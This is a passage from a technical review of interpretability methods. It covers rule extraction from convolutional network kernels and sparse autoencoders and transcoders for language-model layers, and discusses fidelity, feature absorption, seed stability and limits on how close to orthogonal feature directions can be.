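Ngan and colleagues tested ERIC on medical images, where a network that is right for the wrong reasons could do harm. They trained VGG16 to recognise pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, from 400 X-rays, and trained other networks to recognise COVID-19. In both cases, rules with at most three conditions were enough to approximate the network closely. For pleural effusion, the rules were 93.6 percent accurate, compared with 95.4 percent for the network, and agreed with it on 97.9 percent of images. For COVID-19, the rules matched the network's accuracy of 98.6 percent and agreed with it on 99.7 percent of images.

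These figures are far better than those for rooms and roads, but the tasks were easier for a symbolic method because each had only two classes. The pleural-effusion validation set contained just 80 images, so one image changes the result by 1.25 percentage points. Ngan and colleagues also trained the networks with Elite BackProp, a technique that makes each class rely on a few strongly responding kernels. They illustrated the method by distinguishing men from women in photographs of faces, where the rules fell further behind, at 87.3 percent against 93.0 percent for the network.

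To find out what the kernels responded to, they averaged each kernel's maps over the ten images with the highest norms and called the result a fingerprint. The fingerprint recovers some of the positional information that the norm discards, but only because the lungs and heart are in roughly the same place in every frontal X-ray. A fingerprint of a "crowd" kernel from street photographs would mostly be a blur. They then sorted the fingerprints into clusters, four of which matched parts of the chest.

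The rules exposed a likely flaw in the COVID-19 data. One of the three conditions in a rule for COVID-19 involved a kernel that tracked how grey the image was, which is not a medical sign. The COVID-19 images came from one collection and the healthy ones from another, so the network could have used differences in image quality to tell them apart. Ngan and colleagues knew of this risk when they combined the collections. A high fidelity score is useful here because it suggests that the rules deserve attention, whereas the high accuracy alone would have seemed reassuring.

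However, a rule that includes greyness doesn't prove that the network depends on that kernel. Ngan and colleagues also set groups of kernels to zero and measured the network's accuracy. The greyness kernel belonged to a cluster of fingerprints with no clear anatomical region, and removing that cluster hardly affected the COVID-19 networks. Other kernels may carry the same information, or the rule learner may have picked a symbol that only tends to occur alongside the ones the network depends on. Removing up to 60 or 70 percent of kernels at random didn't reduce accuracy much, so ERIC could probably have built an equally faithful program from many different sets of kernels.

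### One kernel, one concept

Rules over kernels are easy to read only if each kernel means one thing, and there is some support for this. Padalkar and colleagues cite a 2014 finding by Zhou and others that kernels in the last layer of scene classifiers become object detectors. In 2026, Sawant and Krejčí still describe kernels as natural detectors of local visual concepts, and count this as an advantage of convolutional networks over transformers for extracting rules.

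The people who built the methods are more doubtful that each kernel represents one concept. Townsend and colleagues assumed this with reservations, and Padalkar and colleagues reject it, citing 2017 work by Xie and others in which kernels represented several concepts. The automatic labelling by Padalkar and colleagues therefore gives a kernel several names when several kinds of object overlap with its strongest responses.

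In the labelled programs of the 2023 workshop version, one kernel is named "countertop1_toilet1_sink1" and appears in the rule "if countertop1_toilet1_sink1, then bathroom". Padalkar and colleagues read this as "a combination of countertop, toilet, and sink", but the name doesn't specify whether the kernel requires all three objects or responds to any one of them. It may well respond to any one, in which case a kitchen with a countertop could satisfy the rule.

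Duplicate concepts cause a different problem. The same program has eight kernels named "cabinet". Its first rule for kitchens requires one cabinet kernel to be on, along with at least one of two others, and further cabinet kernels can cancel the exceptions for beds and for the countertop kernel. Padalkar and colleagues summarize this in English as cabinets, no bed and no countertop-toilet-sink combination. But under the actual rule, an image with a bed can still count as a kitchen if the right cabinet kernel is on. In the program for roads, one rule for forest roads requires "trees3" and "not trees2", which no image could satisfy if both names meant "trees".

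The rule works because the two kernels respond to different things, perhaps one to dense foliage and the other to bare trunks, but their shared name hides this difference. The program still describes precisely which kernels were on or off, but it loses that precision when a person replaces the kernel numbers with words.

Merging similar kernels removes some of the duplication. Padalkar and colleagues compared kernels' maps on the images that activate them most and treated similar kernels as one symbol. For desert roads, forest roads and streets, this cut the number of symbols from 16 to 12 and the program from 26 conditions to 18, while accuracy stayed at 92 percent. For five kinds of room, the program shrank from 131 conditions to 83. These results are good evidence that many kernels overlap in what they detect. Merging doesn't help with a kernel that detects several things, since it can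 only make a symbol broader.

The X-ray networks give a rough idea of how common unclear kernels are. In the pleural-effusion networks, 66 percent of the fingerprints fell into the cluster without a clear anatomical region. Some of these kernels responded to the borders of the image and others to scattered areas that made no sense together. The 66 percent doesn't measure how many kernels are polysemantic, because a kernel that detects one thing, such as a texture that occurs anywhere in the lung, can also have an unclear fingerprint. But location failed to explain most of the layer, even in networks whose training encouraged distinct kernels.

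Padalkar and colleagues tested the meaning of kernels more directly. They trained a network on deserts, highways and lakes, then wrote a rule by hand for a class that was not in the training data, "if sand and water, then beach". The rule was true for 690 of 1,000 beach photographs. They take this as a sign that kernels work as individual concept detectors. However, they applied the rule only to beaches, so even a rule that was true for every photograph would have scored 1,000. Applying it to deserts and lakes as well would show whether the two kernels were detecting sand and water or something much more general.

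### Rule extraction since 2024

Nearly all the results from 2020 to 2024 come from VGG16, a 2014 network design, and from small sets of classes. More recent work mostly drops either the kernel as the unit or the fixed threshold.

Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, extract rules from single neurons at any layer of a finished network. They choose each neuron's threshold by how well it separates one class from all the others, which they call purity:

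purity(*t*) = (share of the class with activation ≥ *t*) + (share of other inputs with activation < *t*)

A threshold that puts every input on one side has a purity of 1, and a perfect threshold has a purity of 2. Suppose again that four images have norms 2, 4, 9 and 1, and that the images with norms 4 and 9 are streets. Only one of the two streets exceeds ERIC's threshold, and neither of the other images does, so its purity is 1.5. A threshold of 3 separates the streets from the other images, so its purity is 2.

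For each class, Geng and colleagues' method, NEUROLOGIC, keeps the neurons with the highest purity, lists the on/off patterns that occur in the class, and uses a decision tree to reduce the list to a few rules. On four small benchmarks the rules were short. On MAGIC, for example, NEUROLOGIC produced 6 clauses (groups of conditions joined by "and") with an average of 3.6 conditions each, while an older method, ECLAIRE, produced 392 clauses. NEUROLOGIC's fidelity on MAGIC was 90.8 percent, slightly below the 91.5 percent of CGXPLAIN, the best method on that benchmark. It had the highest fidelity on only one of the four benchmarks, so its advantage is mainly in rule length and speed.

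Choosing thresholds by class also changes what the symbols mean. In ERIC, each kernel has one threshold, and its symbol can appear in rules for any class. A purity threshold is the point at which a neuron becomes useful evidence for "street", which may be far from the point at which a crowd appears in the picture. Close to the output, the purest neurons may encode little more than the class itself, and a rule built from them would be faithful but wouldn't explain much.

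NEUROLOGIC extends rule extraction to transformers. Geng and colleagues applied it to DistilBERT, a small six-layer language model, using about 5,000 Twitter posts, each labelled with one of four emotions. Since a token's vector can't be viewed as an image, they link a symbol to words by masking a word and checking whether the symbol switches from true to false.

Other tools also use a decision tree but give it different inputs. *Prophecy* (2025) learns rules over a network's neurons and can pass them to Marabou, a program that tries to prove statements about neural networks. Users can base the rules' conditions on whether neurons are on or off, or on their numerical values. A researcher could therefore compare the two kinds of condition on the same neurons with the same tree learner.

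*Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025), a replication study, starts from concepts instead of neurons. A person first labels the inputs that have a certain property. For handwritten digits, each property corresponds to a set of digits. A decision tree then identifies neuron values associated with the property, and the leaf that covers the most inputs supplies the rule. One of the networks was an image classifier trained by others, which the replication team analysed unchanged. Because the concept comes first, nobody has to guess a kernel's meaning afterwards. However, the method can find only properties that someone has labelled, and a rule from a single leaf will miss inputs that have the property but reach a different leaf.

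In *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches* (December 2025), Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues wrote rules about single pixels and small patches at fixed places in the image, rather than about kernels. A rule for the digit 9, for example, requires patches around the loop that look like part of a 9 and a patch lower down that does not look like part of an 8. They also added a layer that divides the input values into steps and trained a second model on the patch results, so the method doesn't purely interpret an existing network.

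Their results help show what ERIC gains by discarding position. For handwritten digits, which sit in the centre of the image, 1,825 rules agreed with the network on 99.05 percent of test images, and each rule covered 473 training images on average. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, they needed 22,233 rules, each covering only about six training images. A cat can appear anywhere and at any size, so describing it by fixed positions takes a separate rule for each arrangement, whereas a kernel's norm stays about the same when the cat moves.

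The reported fidelity for CIFAR-10 was 76.55 percent, but this overstates the agreement because Boutay and colleagues counted the program as agreeing with the network when no rule applied to an image, which happened for 24.42 percent of the test images. Among images to which at least one rule applied, the agreement works out to about 69 percent. The same correction makes almost no difference for digits.

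*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) objects to training a network first and writing rules for it later, because the approximation leaves an "irreducible fidelity gap". It proposes networks whose neurons correspond to logical formulas from the start, so that under certain conditions the formula describes the network exactly. The objection is right in one respect, because if two images activate exactly the same kernels but the network assigns them to different classes, every program over those symbols must be wrong about the network's output for at least one of them.

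But with 512 symbols, such pairs are likely to be rare, since 512 on/off values allow more than 10¹⁵⁰ patterns and most photographs will have a unique one. Much of the loss in ERIC and NeSyFOLD may come from the limits that keep the rules short. Training an unrestricted classifier, such as a small neural network, on the same kernel symbols would test this. If it agreed with VGG16 on nearly all new photographs, the thresholds would have kept enough information, and the loss would come from the short rules. If it also fell 20 points behind, better rules over the same symbols could not close the gap.

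## Learning a sparse dictionary for a layer

Dictionary learning starts from the same activations as rule extraction, but it learns new units instead of accepting the network's kernels.

### One feature across two kernels

Suppose a layer has two kernels, and at one position in a photograph they output 3 and 4. With thresholds of 2, both kernel symbols are true, and a reader would report two things in the picture. But suppose the two outputs always rise and fall together, so that a faint example gives (1.5, 2) and a strong one gives (6, 8). All these activations lie on one line, and a single number is enough to describe each of them. The line runs along (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and

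(3, 4) = 5 × (0.6, 0.8)

so the activation contains one feature with strength 5.

We can't tell which description is better from this activation alone, because it also equals 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), with one feature for each kernel. The choice depends on the other activations. If most of them lie along (0.6, 0.8), a dictionary with that direction can reconstruct each one from a single feature. If the two kernels' outputs vary independently, few activations lie along that direction, and the kernels themselves are better units.

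### Training the dictionary

Researchers first run the network on a large sample of inputs and collect the layer's activations. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, used 500 million tokens of text for each dictionary and drew the activations at random from a buffer of 250,000. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) then learns to rebuild each activation *x* in two steps:

*f* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*)

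*x̂* = *Df* + *c*

The encoder *E* computes a reading for each feature, and the offsets *b* raise or lower these readings. The ReLU then sets negative readings to zero, which gives the strengths *f*. The decoder *D*, whose columns are the feature directions, adds up these directions weighted by *f*, then adds a constant *c*. After training, the columns of *D* are the dictionary.

An encoder that only projects the activation onto each dictionary direction would not give the right feature values. If the dictionary contains (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the activation (3, 4) has projections 5, 3 and 4. Adding the three directions scaled by these values gives (6, 8), twice the real activation, so the encoder also needs a way to set the second and third features to zero.

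One method adds a penalty on the sum of the strengths, the *ℓ*₁ norm, to the reconstruction error:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*Σ*f*ᵢ

Both descriptions reconstruct (3, 4) exactly, but the penalty is 5*λ* for the single feature and 7*λ* for the pair, so training moves towards the single feature. The penalty also shrinks the strengths. With only the first feature active, the loss is (5 − *f*)² + *λf*, which is lowest at *f* = 5 − *λ*/2. If *λ* is 1, the strength is 4.5 instead of 5. Researchers also have to fix the length of every direction at 1, since otherwise training could halve the penalty by halving the strengths and doubling the lengths, without changing the reconstruction.

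The other common method, TopK, keeps the *k* largest readings and sets the rest to zero. With *k* = 1, only the reading of 5 remains and the reconstruction is exact. TopK doesn't shrink the strengths, and it lets the researcher choose the number of active features directly, but it uses as many features for an image of a blank wall as for one of a busy street. BatchTopK lets the number vary by choosing the largest readings across a whole batch. For 100 activations and *k* = 32, it keeps the 3,200 largest. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature and leaves readings above it unchanged, whereas ERIC and the binarised SAEs of Quirke and colleagues record only whether each feature is on or off.

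### Describing an output or reproducing a computation

An SAE trained on an MLP layer's output never receives the layer's input, so it can describe what the layer produced but not how. For example, a layer might take a number and output its absolute value. An SAE can reconstruct this output perfectly with one feature whose strength equals the output, but a strength of 3 could come from an input of 3 or −3. A transcoder, which has to predict the output from the input, needs one feature for positive inputs and another for negative ones, the two cases that the layer handles differently.

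With *x* as the layer's input and *y* as its output, the formulas are:

SAE: *ŷ* = *D* TopK(*Ey* + *b*) + *c*

transcoder: *ŷ* = *D* TopK(*Ex* + *b*) + *c*

skip-transcoder: *ŷ* = *D* TopK(*Ex* + *b*) + *Sx* + *c*

Training minimises ‖*y* − *ŷ*‖² in all three. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore treats SAEs and transcoders as one learning problem with different inputs and targets. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) applies the same approach to several layers at once, rebuilding each MLP output in a vision transformer from features at that layer and all earlier ones.

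The skip-transcoder's extra matrix, *S*, adds a linear function of the input to the output. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) added this matrix because a sparse transcoder is less flexible than a real MLP layer. With 32 active features, small changes in the input can move the transcoder's output in at most 32 independent directions, while they can move the MLP layer's output in many more.

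They trained dictionaries of 32,768 to 131,072 features on the MLP layers of several small language models. The table shows detection scores in percent (higher is better) and substitution loss as a percentage rise in cross-entropy (lower is better). A dash marks combinations without a result.

| Model | *k* | Detection: SAE | Detection: transcoder | Detection: skip-transcoder | Loss rise: SAE | Loss rise: transcoder | Loss rise: skip-transcoder |
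|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 32 | 70.2 | 78.7 | 80.9 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 160M | 64 | 67.2 | 77.5 | 81.1 | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.59 |
| Pythia 410M | 32 | 72.7 | – | 83.8 | 0.49 | – | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 71.7 | – | 79.4 | 1.50 | – | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 75.8 | – | 79.6 | 1.60 | – | 0.53 |

Skip-transcoders did better than SAEs on both measures in every row. Plain transcoders' features were easier to describe than the SAEs', but plain transcoders raised the loss more. Their loss also got worse when *k* doubled, even though more active features should help. Small differences between single runs therefore deserve little weight. Transcoders also have the harder task, because an SAE receives the output it has to rebuild.

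The skip-transcoder has a lower loss, but the part of its output that comes from *Sx* doesn't pass through any feature. That part has no interpretation yet, and Paulo and colleagues leave finding one to later work. A skip-transcoder that relied mostly on *S* could reproduce the layer's output very faithfully while its features explained very little of it.

None of these scores shows whether a dictionary found the units that the layer uses, because in ordinary networks nobody knows what those units are. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a small language model in which the units are known. Each of its MLP layers has 8,192 neurons, only 8 of which can be active at once, and the layer's output is the sum of their output directions. They gave an SAE and a transcoder the correct width and *k*, then looked for the learned direction closest to each neuron's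 output direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE, which correspond to angles of about 45 and 62 degrees. This supports the case for transcoders, although the test favors them because the layer has exactly the form of a transcoder. A transcoder could in principle copy the layer perfectly, but on average the trained one did not recover the neurons' directions accurately.

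### Choosing the width

A dictionary's width is its number of features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs of different widths on one layer of GPT-2 small. Four of them show the trend:

| Width | Average active features | Squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 96.5% |
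| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 97.5% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

"Loss recovered" compares the reconstruction with the crude alternative of replacing the activation with zeros:

loss recovered = (*L*(zeros) − *L*(reconstruction)) / (*L*(zeros) − *L*(original))

High percentages can be misleading because substituting zeros raises the loss so much. If the original loss is 3, the loss with zeros is 11 and the loss with the reconstruction is 3.4, the dictionary recovers 95 percent of the increase. But the substitution loss is still 0.4, which means the typical probability of the correct next token has fallen by a third.

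Widening the dictionary has diminishing returns. Doubling the width from 768 features reduced the squared error by 18 percent, though part of that reduction came from an increase in the number of active features. Doubling it from 49,152 features reduced the error by 6 percent.

Leask and colleagues tested what the additional features do by inserting features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, one at a time. A feature that lowers the reconstruction error captures something the smaller dictionary missed, while one that raises it mostly repeats what is already there. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". The smallest dictionary therefore missed some features entirely and represented others more coarsely.

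But reconstruction error can't be the only guide to width. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per input could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each its own feature. In their tests on Gemma 2 2B, widening dictionaries from about 4,000 to 65,000 features generally improved both loss recovered and automated interpretability scores, but most SAE designs became worse at keeping separate concepts in separate features.

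### Choosing how many features are active

Allowing more active features usually makes a dictionary more faithful but harder to read. When Paulo and colleagues raised *k* from 32 to 64 for the SAE on Pythia 160M, the increase in loss shrank from 1.10 to 0.79 percent, but the detection score fell from 70.2 to 67.2. Karvonen and colleagues consider 50 to 150 active features a reasonable compromise across their tests, although two tests of whether features separate concepts gave better results with more than 400. Even with 50 features, the description of a single token is far longer than any rule in Townsend and colleagues' programs.

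It would help if readers could stop after the first few features. In an ordinary TopK dictionary they can't do so safely, because training rewards only the complete set of *k*. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, changed the loss to the average error over every possible stopping point:

loss = (1/*k*) Σⱼ ‖*x* − *x̂*ⱼ‖²

where *x̂*ⱼ uses only the *j* strongest features and *j* runs from 1 to *k*. On Gemma 2 2B, their single dictionary matched or beat dictionaries trained separately for 32, 64 and 128 active features. Its interpretability score was almost the same at 128 features as at 32, whereas ordinary dictionaries trained with *k* = 128 scored lower than those trained with *k* = 32. The tests covered only one language model, and automated scores stood in for human readers.

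### Dead, split and absorbed features

Some features are dead, meaning they never fire even on a large sample of inputs. Under TopK, a feature whose reading is never among the *k* largest contributes nothing to the output, so the reconstruction error gives no training signal for improving it. Wide, very sparse layers are especially prone to this. In the language models that Korznikov and colleagues built with TopK layers, 3.5 percent of neurons were dead when each layer had 8,192 neurons with 8 active, and 22.9 percent were dead when each layer had 16,384. Common remedies include resetting dead features to new random values and training them to predict the error that the active features leave. Dead features make an explanation's vocabulary smaller than its nominal width, but they don't distort the explanation.

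Researchers can see splitting by comparing dictionaries of different widths. Leask and colleagues cite a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that a larger dictionary replaced with three features for letters, digits and encoded characters. The three features may be better for some questions, but a rule about base64 in general now has to join all three with "or".

Wider dictionaries can also combine separate concepts into a single feature. If each input shows one of three colours and one of three shapes, six features are enough to describe every input, with two active at a time. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination such as "blue square", needs only one active feature per input. This is sparser, but the dictionary no longer has a feature for the colour that a blue square and a blue circle share.

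Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of an existing dictionary. This second SAE described each direction with about four of 2,304 more basic ones. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. But the second SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so many features contain something that these parts don't capture.

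Absorption happens when one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". Suppose the activation for a pig is *m* + *p*, where the mammal direction *m* and the pig direction *p* are perpendicular and have length 1. Using both features at strength 1 gives an *ℓ*₁ penalty of 2*λ*. A single feature along *m* + *p*, scaled to length 1, rebuilds the same activation at strength √2, with a penalty of about 1.41*λ*. The loss is therefore lower if the pig feature absorbs the mammal direction and the mammal feature is inactive on pigs.

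The resulting gaps can look arbitrary. In an example from Karvonen and colleagues, a feature for words that start with S fires on 95 percent of them, but more specific features fire instead on the other 5 percent. To measure this, they train a simple classifier to find the direction for each first letter, then compute the fraction of that direction in the reconstruction that comes from features other than the letter's main ones. This fraction is the absorption score. If the main feature contributes 1 and others contribute 3, the score is 0.75.

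Absorption got worse as dictionaries got wider in every design they tested, but only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. These train several nested dictionaries together, and the smallest has to reconstruct activations without the later, more specific features. This protects general features but makes reconstruction slightly worse. Absorption may account for some of the low-sensitivity features that Tian and colleagues found. It also harms negated conditions, since "no mammal" would be true for pigs if the mammal feature didn't fire on them.

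### Different dictionaries from different seeds

A number called the seed determines the random weights from which training starts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds. They paired the features of two dictionaries one to one to maximise their similarity. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7.

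Two dictionaries trained with different seeds on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M shared only 42 percent of their 32,768 features. For dictionaries of about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. Training more dictionaries produced matches for some of the remaining features, but with nine seeds, about 35 percent of the features on Pythia still appeared in only one dictionary. Features found with many seeds were easier to describe on average, but some unmatched features also had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases and had a detection score of 0.87, although its cosine similarity to the closest feature in the other dictionary was only 0.10.

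Leask and colleagues report a much higher figure, with close matches for 94 percent of features in dictionaries of the same size. The two results may be compatible, because Leask and colleagues used an *ℓ*₁ penalty and compared only decoder directions, while Paulo and Belrose mainly used TopK and required the encoders to match as well. Paulo and Belrose also found that *ℓ*₁ dictionaries were more stable than TopK ones at the same sparsity. Stability fell as width or *k* increased and rose with longer training.

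Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained TopK transcoders of several widths on a layer of Gemma 3 4B. The number of features with a close match when trained with another seed rose from 9,800 in a dictionary of about 32,000 to 22,000 in one of about a million, but their share of the dictionary fell from 30 to 2 percent. These repeatable features fire more often than the rest, so their share of all activations fell less, from 29.6 to 13.7 percent.

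A rule written over the features of one dictionary may therefore have no counterpart in another. Kernels stay the same unless somebody retrains the network, although the X-ray experiments suggested that different sets of kernels can also support equally faithful programs. Peng and colleagues consider SAEs most useful for discovering concepts that a researcher could not have specified in advance. This use doesn't require a unique dictionary, since training with a second seed can add concepts to the list. Showing that the network itself uses a particular feature requires much stronger evidence than one dictionary can provide.

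### Learned features and the layer's own neurons

Many of the repeatable features in Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoders closely match the layer's own neurons. In the narrowest transcoder, 7,600 of the 9,800 repeatable features had encoder and decoder directions close to those of a single neuron. In the widest, 10,500 of 22,000 did, so neurons don't account for all the repeatable features. Across 13 published transcoders, features that matched neurons were rare in early layers but typically supplied around half of all activations in late ones.

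Shabalin and Piotrowski then tested the neurons themselves as a dictionary. For each token they kept only the most active neurons, about 50, and set the rest to zero. This gave an FVU above 1, which is worse than always outputting the average. After they trained one linear map to correct the output, the KL divergence from the original model fell below that of the transcoders, though the FVU remained much higher than theirs. They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct has little effect on the model's behaviour.

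The neurons were less convincing as a vocabulary than the transcoder features. Their strongest activations were about as easy to interpret, but their scores dropped noticeably when the test included weaker activations. They also missed very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski took the best transcoder feature and the best neuron for each of 1,500 two-word phrases and checked the example that activated each most strongly. The feature's strongest example was the right phrase in 75.6 percent of cases, while the neuron's almost never was.

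These results weaken the case for always replacing a layer's own units with learned directions in explanations. In late layers, neurons can be more faithful than learned directions if only their strongest activations are kept. A kernel symbol with a high threshold also keeps only strong responses. But all the tests used language models, and the neurons kept their graded values, so the results don't show that kernel symbols would perform as well.

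### Interactions between features

A rule can give a combination such as "crowd and no grass" a meaning that none of its parts has, whereas a weighted sum adds the same amount for a feature whatever else is active. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, argues that weighted sums therefore miss much of what networks represent. For example, "surprise" suggests joy when it appears with "birthday" but anxiety with "diagnosis".

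To test this, Claflin extended an SAE for a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, a language model with three billion parameters. The extension has a linear part, a second weighted sum of the feature strengths, and a part based on their pairwise products, *f*ᵢ*f*ⱼ. A product is nonzero only when both features are active, so it can represent an interaction. Training the SAE and the extension together reduced the reconstruction error by 41.3 percent, from 0.275 to 0.162, and roughly halved the KL divergence.

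Claflin also changed the strength of one unit learned from the interaction part and measured the effect on formal and emotional words. The effect on one quality depended on the other (*p* = 0.027), as expected for an interaction. However, Claflin had picked this unit from 7,500 because it responded most strongly to the same two qualities, so the result is only suggestive.

Claflin's own breakdown supports a reply to the objection, because most of the improvement came from the linear part. In an earlier version, which added the extension to a finished SAE, the linear part supplied 95.5 percent of the correction and the products 4.5 percent. In the jointly trained version, the linear part alone reduced the KL divergence by 50.9 percent, and adding the products raised this to 51.9 percent. The linear part is still a weighted sum of features, and one could merge it into the dictionary by changing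 the directions. Its large share therefore suggests that the original SAE was not the best weighted sum available. The joint training used 5 million tokens, a hundredth of the amount in *SAEBench*, so insufficient training of the baseline may be part of the reason. The products did reduce the KL divergence by 8.6 percent on their own, and a more flexible interaction term might reduce it further.

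A weighted sum also assumes less than the objection implies. It requires features to add up within one activation, but later layers can still respond to their combinations. Transcoders can represent such a response directly. If "surprise" and "birthday" each have a strength of 0 or 1, a feature with the strength

ReLU(surprise + birthday − 1)

is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise, which is exactly a logical "and". The difficulty is the number of possible combinations. A dictionary of 8,192 features has about 33.6 million pairs, so only a small fraction can have features of their own, and a reader who sees "birthday surprise" in the list can't tell from its name alone that the layer built it from two others.

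## How close to orthogonal the directions should be

A layer with 512 kernels has 512 perpendicular axes at each position of an image, so changing one kernel's value doesn't change the other 511. A dictionary of 4,096 learned features in the same space has to include directions that are not perpendicular to each other.

Kernels with orthogonal directions can still respond to the same things. NeSyFOLD's program for rooms had eight kernels named "cabinet", all with axes perpendicular to one another. Orthogonality only ensures that one unit's reading includes nothing from the other units' directions.

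### What overlap costs

For two directions of length 1, the overlap is the cosine of the angle between them. Someone who measures a feature by projecting the activation onto its direction gets

reading on feature *j* = *f*ⱼ + Σ *f*ᵢ cos(*d*ᵢ, *d*ⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the other features and is the interference. Suppose "crowd" is active with strength 2, "market" is absent, and their directions have a cosine of 0.3. The reading on "market" is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, so a symbol with a threshold of 0.5 would report a market.

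Small overlaps between feature directions add up. If 50 features of strength 1 are active and each has a cosine of 0.04 with an absent feature, the absent feature's false reading is 2 when all the cosines are positive and typically about 0.28 when their signs are random.

An encoder can avoid some interference by reading a feature along a different direction from the one the dictionary uses for it. For example, it can measure "crowd" without picking up "market" by reading along a direction perpendicular to "market". This makes it more sensitive to noise, by 5 percent if the cosine between the dictionary directions for "crowd" and "market" is 0.3 and by a factor of 2.3 if it is 0.9. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports an average cosine of only 0.57 between features' encoder and decoder directions, and lower values for features with close neighbours. An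 encoder cannot avoid all interference this way, because a direction in 512 dimensions can be perpendicular to at most 511 independent directions, and the dictionary has 4,095 others.

### The least overlap a dictionary can have

In 1974 Welch published a lower limit on overlap. Among *n* directions of length 1 in *d* dimensions, with *n* greater than *d*, some pair must have a cosine of at least

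√((*n* − *d*) / (*d*(*n* − 1)))

in absolute value. For 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, this is √(3,584 / (512 × 4,095)), or about 0.041.

To prove this, suppose the directions are the unit-length columns of a matrix *D*. The sum of all squared cosines, including each direction's cosine of 1 with itself, equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues of *DD*ᵀ. Its *d* eigenvalues add up to *n*, so the sum of their squares is at least *n*²/*d*, reached when each equals *n*/*d*. Subtracting the *n* self-pairs and dividing by the remaining *n*(*n* − 1) pairs gives the smallest possible average squared cosine between different directions. The largest squared cosine is at least this average.

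The limit rises slowly as the number of directions grows. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) also states a stronger version of the bound, which gives only about 0.051 for a million directions in 512 dimensions.

Even when the interference between each pair of features is at its minimum, the total is large. A feature's squared cosines with all the others add up to at least *n*/*d* − 1 on average, which is 7 here. If a feature has strength 2, its squared false readings add up to at least 28 on average, compared with 4 for its own squared reading. Training can't remove this interference, but it can spread it out. If the 28 is spread evenly over the other 4,095 features, each has a false reading of about 0.08, which a modest threshold removes.

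The average squared cosine doesn't show whether interference is spread out or concentrated in close pairs, which a designer has to worry about. Eight identical copies of the 512 axes also make 4,096 directions with the smallest possible average, but every feature then has seven duplicates. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) derives a limit on close pairs from this average. At the minimum above, the limit is an average of 78 partners per feature with cosines of 0.3 or more. Random directions in 512 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.044, so a low average requires no training.

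Close pairs also make explanations ambiguous. Miller and colleagues restate a 2005 theorem which guarantees that a description with at most *K* active features is the only one of that size if

*K* < ½(1 + 1/*μ*)

where *μ* is the largest cosine in absolute value. Even a dictionary that reached the Welch limit of 0.041 would have this guarantee only up to 12 active features. A single pair with a cosine of 0.3 reduces it to two. The theorem covers the worst case, so many longer descriptions may still be unique, but it doesn't protect the 50 or more active features that sparse autoencoders often use.

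### Rotating the axes

Researchers can keep exact right angles by rotating the layer's axes. Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the direction along which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. In 512 dimensions, the 512 components rebuild every activation exactly, but most are non-zero on a typical image, so the description isn't sparse.

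PCA can also mix concepts whose directions are not orthogonal. Suppose two features point along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and vary independently with equal variance. The principal components then point along (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89). The first responds equally to both features, and the second is positive for one and negative for the other, so neither component represents a single concept.

A rotation can recover the features if the layer stores no more features than it has dimensions and their directions are all at right angles. But PCA finds the right rotation only if the features vary by different amounts. When they vary equally, every rotation explains the variation equally well, so choosing the right one requires a method that looks for sparse values.

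### Penalising close pairs

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, kept more features than dimensions but added a penalty for close neighbours to the training loss:

penalty = *γ* × average over *i* of (maxⱼ cos(*d*ᵢ, *d*ⱼ))²

For each feature, the formula squares the cosine between its direction and that of the most similar other feature. To save computation, the search covers random groups of 8,192 features instead of the whole dictionary. The formula doesn't penalise opposite directions, but this does little harm because the ReLU sets negative readings to zero.

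The penalty targets absorption. When a pig feature absorbs the mammal direction at equal strength, its direction has a cosine of 0.71 with the mammal feature, so the penalty makes this shortcut more expensive. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. With 70 active features, the penalty reduced absorption by 65 percent compared with BatchTopK. They repeated the test on layer 20 of the same model and of Llama 3 8B:

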